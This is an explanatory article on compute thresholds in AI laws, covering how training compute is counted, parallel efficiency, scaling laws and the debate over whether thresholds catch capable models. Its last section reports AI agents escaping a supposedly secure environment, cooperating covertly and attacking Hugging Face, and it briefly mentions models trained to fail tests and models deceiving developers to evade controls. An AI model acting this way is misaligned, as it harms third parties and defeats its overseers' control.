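# Parallel efficiency limits and compute thresholds in AI regulation

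## What a compute threshold counts and how parallel hardware loses efficiency

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations written into a law. A developer that uses more than that number to train an AI model takes on legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing safety plans or reporting serious incidents. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. Lawmakers wanted a stand-in for how capable a model is. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act (published online by Mishcon de Reya), describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

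A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips. These chips spend some of their time waiting for data from each other, so two developers who run the same number of chips for the same number of weeks can end with different operation counts. Some of the arithmetic the chips do would also have been unnecessary on a smaller machine, so models trained with the same count can differ in strength.

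### Operations, speed and totals

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The AI Act's own definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is a little wider and covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, that includes copying a number from one place to another, which the usual estimates leave out. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, which is confusing because compute thresholds are set in total operations. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning where the law covers it.

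Nobody counts the operations one at a time. Developers estimate the total in one of two ways, and the EU's executive body sets out both in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, one of the Commission's examples, comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every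 parameter is used for every token, and it leaves out the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once.

The other estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Compute in FLOP is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumed a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, and calculated about 10^23 FLOP.

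U is the weakest term in the formula because the Commission describes it only as the average percentage of chip utilisation. Common monitoring software reports a percentage with nearly the same name, but it measures only how often a chip was doing any work. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while running at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed, so a developer who used the first figure instead of the second would more than double the count. The model-based formula avoids this problem but works less well for designs that are not dense. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a volume of the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines the limits of both formulas and argues for standard methods.

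### The laws and their lines

Duties under the AI Act increase in steps. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as a "general-purpose AI model" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The 10^23 figure is only indicative. Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", for which the Act itself sets a threshold. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations. The EU's 2026 amendments did not change this number. "Cumulative" covers work meant to improve the model before release, and the preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

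A provider can try to rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, and may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof lies with the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so the Act's drafters did not expect the value of an operation to stay constant.

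These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers with models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

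California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is blunter because its definition leaves no room for rebuttal. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total "shall include computing for the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A foundation model above this threshold is a frontier model even if it turns out to be weak. A developer who has started training a foundation model and intends to exceed 10^26 operations is already a "frontier developer". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

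Chips can do some of a model's arithmetic on whole numbers, so if a law mentions only floating-point operations, someone could argue that this work does not count. California's wording prevents that argument by including integer operations.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. To be covered under the original act, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It drops the cost test, so a run above the compute threshold will be covered even if it costs less than $100 million. The law takes effect on 1 January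 2027.

Illinois uses the same threshold as the other two states. SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, sets it at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights.

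The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. They cover few models so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number above 10^26 at a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Ten months later, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three state laws as enacted. An earlier federal reporting threshold of 10^26, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

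California's compute threshold may change, because the state's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### How the Commission counts

SB 53 sets a compute threshold and lists the training stages to include, but its definition gives no method for counting the compute. The European Commission's guidelines provide a method for the EU's AI Act. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

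A provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute that directly updates the parameters and compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, reasoning that the developer needed the other 90 to find the 10.

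Several things need not count:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), because they do not improve the model;
- research experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs go into training a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
- the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
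- recomputation of activations.

The last item, recomputing activations, concerns parallel hardware directly. Activations are the intermediate results of the prediction step, and the later adjustment step needs them again. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. Recomputing all of them means running the prediction step twice, which raises the arithmetic by a third, from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. The Commission does not count these extra operations. California's definition does not mention recomputation, but it clearly consists of integer or floating-point operations performed during training, so a cautious lawyer could well advise a developer to include it.

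The Commission counts repeated training data in full. One of its reference models was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the guidelines count as about 10 trillion tokens. A model probably learns much less from the hundredth reading of a text than from the first, but each reading takes the same number of operations. The guidelines also count operations equally in all number formats, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, although chips do low-precision arithmetic much faster.

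Providers should estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, and the estimate may be off by as much as 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may really use 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. For any reported figure between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could fall on either side. Nobody checks these estimates independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, observes that the existing regimes all rely on figures that developers report about themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU threshold also leaves out the operations a model uses when it answers.

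### Speedup, and two laws that seem to disagree

Suppose a job takes a time T(1) on one processor and T(N) on N processors. The speedup is the ratio of the two, and parallel efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of processors:

S = T(1) / T(N)

E = S / N

If 100 processors finish a job 100 times faster than one would, efficiency is 100%. If they finish it 50 times faster, efficiency is 50%, and the job uses twice as much processor time as it would on one processor.

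Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued in 1967 that most jobs contain a part that nobody can divide. Call that part s, as a fraction of the time the job takes on one processor. Extra processors shorten only the rest, so

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

With s = 0.05 and N = 1,024 processors, the speedup is 19.6 and the efficiency is under 2%. Adding more processors can never raise the speedup above 1/s, which is 20.

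In 1988 John Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, objected that people do not use big machines that way. His group had measured speedups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors. Scientists with more processors ran larger problems, he pointed out, and kept the running time about the same. So he took s as a fraction of the time on the parallel machine, and asked how long one processor would need for the same enlarged job:

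S = s + (1 − s) × N

With the same 5% and the same 1,024 processors, the speedup is 973 and efficiency is 95%.

Both answers are right because "5% serial" means two different things. In Amdahl's case, the serial part is 5% of the running time of a fixed job on one processor. On 1,024 processors, the divisible part takes almost no time, and the serial part takes up 98% of the running time while 1,023 processors stand idle. In Gustafson's case, the serial part is 5% of the running time after the job has grown to fill the machine. One processor would need 973 times as long for that larger job, and the serial part would be only about 0.005% of the total. Amdahl's formula also gives 973 when the unrounded value of that percentage is used, so the same mathematics describes both ways of using a computer.

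AI developers use more chips both to train a given model faster and to train larger models. A company that wants to finish a given model in one month instead of three faces the limit described by Amdahl's law. Training is partly serial because each update to the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. The company can use more chips by processing more examples in each update, but the time savings diminish sharply beyond a critical batch size. A company that buys more chips to train a larger model in the same three months is closer to the situation described by Gustafson's law. Frontier training has mostly grown in this second way, which is why very large clusters have been worth buying.

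In Amdahl's case, the job contains the same arithmetic on 1,024 processors as on one, so the count used for a threshold does not change, even though the job takes up 52 times as much processor time. In Gustafson's case, the count rises with the size of the job. Both formulas are idealised. They leave out the time processors spend exchanging data, which tends to increase with the number of processors, and they assume that dividing a job adds no arithmetic, which is often untrue.

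Ten processors are searching a list of 1,000 entries for one item, each checking its own block of 100. The item is tenth in the first block, so a single processor working from the top would find it after 10 checks. The ten processors find it just as quickly but make 100 checks in total. The speedup is therefore 1, and 90 of the 100 checks were useless, even though every processor was busy throughout.

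### Capacity, operations performed and operations needed

In the list search and in Amdahl's case alike, parallel efficiency is poor, and the efficiency figure alone does not reveal why. For a threshold the reason is what matters. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- **Capacity** is what the chips could have done at peak speed in the time available, N × L × H.
- **Operations performed** is what they actually did.
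- **Operations needed** is the fewest that would have given the same result, using the same general method with less parallelism.

Idle loss is the gap between capacity and operations performed, and redundant work is the gap between operations performed and operations needed. If one processor would have run at full speed and done only the necessary work, parallel efficiency is operations needed divided by capacity, so it reflects both losses. Real chips fall short of peak speed even when used alone, mostly because they wait for memory, so parallelism does not cause all the idle loss in a training run.

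A training run near the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP shows how much it matters which quantity is counted. Suppose 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Their capacity is 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, they perform 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP of the model's own arithmetic, which is under the American threshold but more than nine times the EU's 10^25. They would pass the EU threshold on the tenth day. Suppose the developer also recomputes all activations and, for illustration, that a quarter of the model's arithmetic was redundant because the work was divided so widely.

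| Quantity, for the same 90 days | FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Operations performed, with full recomputation | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The model's own arithmetic, as the Commission counts it | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Operations needed | 7.0 × 10^25 | No |

Small changes in utilisation would change the result. At 43% utilisation, the model's own arithmetic passes 10^26 within the 90 days, but at 40% it takes another week.

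The thresholds in these laws apply to operations performed, leaving recomputation aside. Idle chips add nothing to an honest count, so they cause no error in it, but they make it harder to check from outside. Ansari's hardware survey rates the records that cloud companies already keep as the most readily available form of monitoring. These records show chip-hours, chip types and power draw. An inspector can work out capacity from the chip-hours and chip types, but only the developer knows the utilisation well. In the example, the billing records would show that the run could have reached 2.3 × 10^26 operations, and the inspector would have to take the developer's word that it stopped at 9.3 × 10^25.

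Redundant work does inflate the count without improving the model, so a wasteful developer reaches the threshold with a weaker model than a careful one would. The size of this distortion is much harder to measure than idle loss. A developer can read utilisation off its own machines, but to find how many operations were needed, it would have to train the model again in a less parallel way, and nobody will do that at 10^26 FLOP just to take a measurement. The evidence has to come from smaller experiments and from other fields where people have run the same task on one processor and on many.

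## The view that training compute is the best first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds claim only that training compute is a better first filter than the alternatives. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but argue that every other way of picking a few models out of thousands for closer attention, preferably before the models are finished, does worse.

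*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes much the same case. It comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Erben and colleagues also make this case, with more reservations, in their study for the EU. Lennart Heim co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a shorter opinion piece in the online AI publication Transformer, responds to the governor of California, who questioned compute thresholds when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

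### What the count has going for it

Heim and Koessler list six useful properties of training compute. The most important, and by their own account the most disputed, is that it rises with capability and therefore with risk. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people come to rely on them. The argument relies on three correlations: more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All three are loose, and Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether compute tracks risk well enough to be a basis for regulation.

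The other properties are practical. Anyone with the right inputs can easily calculate the count, and a developer can do so before training starts. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them closely. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final run begins that the model will cross a threshold. A law can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

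Compute thresholds are also harder to evade than benchmark thresholds. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas one who wants a low benchmark score can train a model to fail the test without losing its abilities. Pistillo and colleagues concede that companies may find creative ways to account for their compute, and others have warned that developers could combine several models that each fall below the threshold. Transformer's writer finds it hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. Cloud companies can check usage from their own records without seeing the model's design or training data, although uncertainty about utilisation makes this check less precise.

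Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

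### The rivals

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics. The ratings are their own judgement, which they describe as a first pass. Six of the eleven show the pattern:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
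| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Training compute scores best on every criterion except correlation with risk, which is presumably the one a safety regulator cares about most. Parameters are as easy to count, but some designs add many parameters without adding much ability, and developers can prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily weakening it. User numbers are available only after release, which is too late if someone steals the model first. "Effective compute" accounts for better algorithms by counting the operations older methods would have needed for the same performance. Nobody has agreed on which measure of performance to use, so Heim and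 Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

Capability evaluations are the most serious alternative to training compute, because they test for the abilities that worry regulators. Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on them alone. Test questions leak into training data, and small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a score. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Evaluators also disagree about methods, so two competent teams could put the same model on opposite sides of a legal line. An outsider trying to settle the disagreement would need deep access that developers have been reluctant to give.

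The other objection is cost. Transformer argues that without a cheap filter, a regulator would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and only the largest companies could afford to comply. This is a good argument against testing every model, but a weaker one against a threshold based on spending, since defenders of compute thresholds themselves say that cost and compute rise together. The better objection to a spending threshold is that prices fall over time and differ between buyers, so the same number of operations can cost different amounts.

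### Two stages, and what counts as failure

Defenders of this view want the compute threshold to serve only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", as Pistillo and colleagues put it. A developer whose model will pass the threshold would first notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needs. Compute alone can trigger some precautions, such as security against theft, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests find nothing worrying.

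Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should attach only light, reversible duties to a crude metric and reserve burdensome, lasting ones for metrics closer to the actual risk. They point to precedents. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does. The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not a particular platform has done harm.

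In a two-stage system, a harmless model above the threshold is a minor error, because its developer only has to complete some paperwork and a round of tests. It would be a serious error if the compute count alone decided whether a company could release a model. The serious error in a two-stage system is a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to look at it. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25. An article in Transformer suggests also covering models as capable as those above the threshold, but concedes that such a clause is "a bit of a fudge".

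Too many false alarms are still a problem, because regulators have limited staff. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. They would rather use training compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26. By that standard, a threshold that catches every advanced model can still fail if it also catches older ones.

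Existing laws follow this design unevenly. The AI Act comes close, because a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the regulated group. California's definition allows no such exemption, but many of the duties it triggers concern publishing plans and reporting incidents, and a crude metric is adequate for those. An annual independent audit, as in Illinois, is harder to justify on the defenders' reasoning when a weak model above the threshold cannot be exempted.

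### What ten times more compute buys

The theoretical support for counting operations comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to training runs of many sizes, that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022, after finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. The 2022 equation is

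L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having too few parameters and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

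The formula from the previous section, C ≈ 6 × P × D, relates compute to parameters and data. For any compute budget C, there is a split between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss. With that split, the sum of the two reducible terms falls in inverse proportion to C^0.154, where the exponent is αβ / (α + β).

At 10^25 FLOP, the best split is about 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, which gives a reducible error of 0.155 and a total loss of 1.845. Ten times more compute divides the reducible error by 10^0.154, or 1.42, which brings it to 0.109 and the total loss to 1.80. The step from the EU's threshold to California's therefore removes about 30% of the reducible error. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 15.8% to 16.5%.

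That looks like a poor return on $63 million. Defenders answer that small, steady reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do. But particular abilities can appear suddenly even though loss falls smoothly, and the equation cannot predict which abilities will appear or when. Its constants also describe only one laboratory's models and data in 2022. The equation supports the claim that more compute, used well, produces a better predictor of text, but the other steps in the argument need other evidence.

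The equation also covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted the law to count only that phase, noting that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. But a year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later training, and they conceded that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

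### How the argument handles parallel waste

Defenders of this view offer part of an answer to the problem of parallel inefficiency. Heim and Koessler say that compute is expensive, that developers plan its use carefully, and that the exact method of measuring it is "not critical" while the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. Including full recomputation of activations makes the count a third too high, which at that rate equals two and a half months of growth. Erben and colleagues say that any major developer will carefully track its compute costs and efficiency. They put typical utilisation at 20% to 60%, partly because some calculations have to wait for others. They also argue that mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 operations for one of 4 × 10^25 is a small error when thresholds work on a tenfold scale.

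The conclusion that cost keeps waste small is an inference from these statements, but it is plausible because the savings from reducing waste would pay for a lot of engineering. The run in the previous section, with 30,000 chips for 90 days, would cost about $117 million at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would finish the same arithmetic in 60 days and save $39 million. Removing the redundant quarter of the arithmetic at 40% utilisation would save $29 million.

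But developers also pay to finish training sooner. A company that expects to earn more than $29 million by releasing its model a few weeks earlier may knowingly accept the redundant work. Cost limits waste only to the value of the time it saves, which could be high in a race between rich companies.

The claim that a filter can tolerate the remaining error is also partly inferred, but it can be checked with the scaling law. If a quarter of the operations in a 10^26 run achieved nothing, the model would be about as good as one trained efficiently with 7.5 × 10^25, and its reducible error would be roughly 5% higher than if every operation had been useful. By comparison, Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. A filter that is still useful despite those improvements can also tolerate a quarter of the operations being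 wasted. The error is also on the cautious side, because if redundant work pushes a weak model over the threshold, the only result is an unnecessary evaluation.

This tolerance doesn't help a developer close to the threshold, and an error in the other direction is harder to tolerate. Lawmakers chose their thresholds with existing models in view, and the compute counts for those models already included a normal amount of waste. A developer that wastes much less than its competitors can match a model above the threshold while staying below it, and the high price of compute gives every developer a reason to waste less.

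## The view that the count misses capable models

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a long essay against compute thresholds. Hooker called them, in their existing form, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She accepts that larger training runs have produced better models for a decade, but argues that the capability gained per operation keeps changing, while a threshold written into a statute stays fixed until someone amends it.

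Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the same month, divides the complaint into two claims, that compute is not the same as capability and that capability is not the same as risk. It notes that doctors use a weight threshold for newborns because good evidence ties low weight directly to harm, and that nobody has comparable evidence for training compute. Because the paper relies heavily on Hooker's essay and Cohere sells language models, the two documents amount to one opinion from an interested party, though that opinion may still be right.

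### Why the value of an operation changes

Hooker gives three reasons a developer can get more from the same compute. Cleaner data helps because a model trained without duplicates and junk needs fewer operations to learn the same things. Better methods also help, including fine-tuning on instructions, learning from a stronger model's outputs, and letting the finished model use tools or reason step by step. A new architecture, the basic design of the network, can change the relationship between compute and performance, as the transformer did for language after 2017.

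A fixed threshold can go out of date quickly as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, training one with the same abilities would take 10^26 after one year, which is no longer above California's threshold, and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 shortly after the third year.

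Hooker also thinks current training is wasteful for a reason unrelated to parallel hardware. Developers usually show a model every example the same number of times. The model learns common patterns early, and much of the later effort goes into rare ones, so it keeps processing examples it has already learned. If someone finds a method that avoids this, the count needed for a strong model will drop, even on the same chips.

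Hooker also cites a network that Google trained in 2012 to recognise cats, using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. The comparison is a good argument against counting processors, but it gives little reason to stop counting operations, since much of the saving probably came from chips that do this kind of arithmetic faster.

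### Small models that beat large ones

The essay's main evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best score rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

But the law counts operations, and these comparisons count parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion, so the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives:

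| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Falcon is more than 22 times the size of the Llama model but used only about five times as much compute, and BLOOM, also 22 times the size, used about half as much compute as the Llama model. The rise in leaderboard scores has the same weakness as evidence, because developers were training small models on increasing amounts of text, so part of the improvement came from extra compute.

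A fivefold gap in the wrong direction is still evidence for Hooker's view, because two competent developers working less than a year apart got very different performance from their compute. The comparison shows that compute ranks models unreliably when their methods differ. It doesn't show a legal threshold missing a dangerous model, since all three models were well below 10^25 and no law's top tier would have applied to them.

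Defenders of compute thresholds already accept that the count is an unreliable measure of capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Transformer's article makes a stronger claim, that although small models sometimes outperform larger ones, "frontier language models have consistently been those trained with ...". If that holds, it hardly matters that compute ranks weaker models poorly, because the strongest model in the world will always be above the threshold.

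### What the sceptics expected

Much of Hooker's argument in 2024 was a forecast. No released model had yet passed 10^26, as far as anyone outside the companies knew, and Hooker worried that a threshold set too high would become "decorative". Some models have passed it since, so it is not purely decorative.

Hooker also complained that no law explained how to count compute. The European Commission has since explained much of this in its guidelines, but only for the EU.

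The sceptics also predicted that ordinary cost-cutting would weaken compute thresholds, even if nobody cheated. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a threshold gives developers another reason to spend less on compute, which they all want to do already. Startups, universities and Chinese companies short of chips all look for ways to train with fewer operations, and they publish many of the results. Ansari lists reusing existing models as one way to stay below a threshold, since fine-tuning takes so little compute.

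The count also misses the compute a model uses after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might match one above it if its owner lets it compute for longer on each answer. The paper adds, however, that a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times more compute per answer may be unable to make good use of most of it.

The sceptics had no example of a leading model that a threshold had missed. Companies keep their training totals secret, so no outsider could identify one.

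### Most Claude models were below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said these included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement the next day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

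McCandlish's explanation is close to Hooker's. Outsiders had overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs, and much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. AI systems are also doing more of the research into algorithms, so progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still called compute an important foundation of AI development, but wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs.

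This is much better evidence than the leaderboard because it concerns operations, comes from a company that knows its own totals, and describes frontier models. It also contradicts the claim that frontier models are always above the threshold, at least when the threshold is 10^26. McCandlish said that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, and that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. A company seeking lighter regulation would be unlikely to volunteer that.

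However, McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain the accounting method. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, which could be the strongest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, replied that McCandlish's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

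Counting recomputed activations can add a third to the compute total, so the accounting method could affect whether a model crosses the threshold.

Distillation raises a harder problem. A company can train a very large model, use its outputs to teach a smaller one, and leave the large model's training out of the smaller one's total, as the Commission's guidelines allow. Nesov suggests that one of the Claude models may have come partly from a larger one in this way. If so, its total would be low because Anthropic didn't need to repeat the larger model's training, which would still have taken a great deal of compute. Defenders could fairly say that the threshold had worked if it applied to the large model. That defense is weaker if the company kept the large model internal and released only the small one.

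Nesov's own estimates show how little outsiders can check. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks the true number was probably several times lower. A regulator working from public clues could have made the same mistake and wrongly believed that the law covered a model.

The scaling laws behind compute thresholds predict a model's loss after pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's record of this loss, notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. So even a compute count that predicted the loss perfectly would miss part of what makes a current model capable.

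Defenders respond to the disclosure by proposing a lower threshold, and McCandlish largely agrees. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. A model at 5 × 10^25 is below the threshold in the American laws but above the EU's. McCandlish said nothing to show that any frontier model was below 10^25.

### The Hugging Face break-in

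California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says the agents had reached the internet from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published that September.

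McCandlish cites the case as a failure of the compute threshold. That may be right, but "reporting threshold" could also mean the level of harm at which an incident must be reported. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and most of its definition depends on how much harm occurred. It covers, for example, loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside this definition even if the model had used 10^27 operations.

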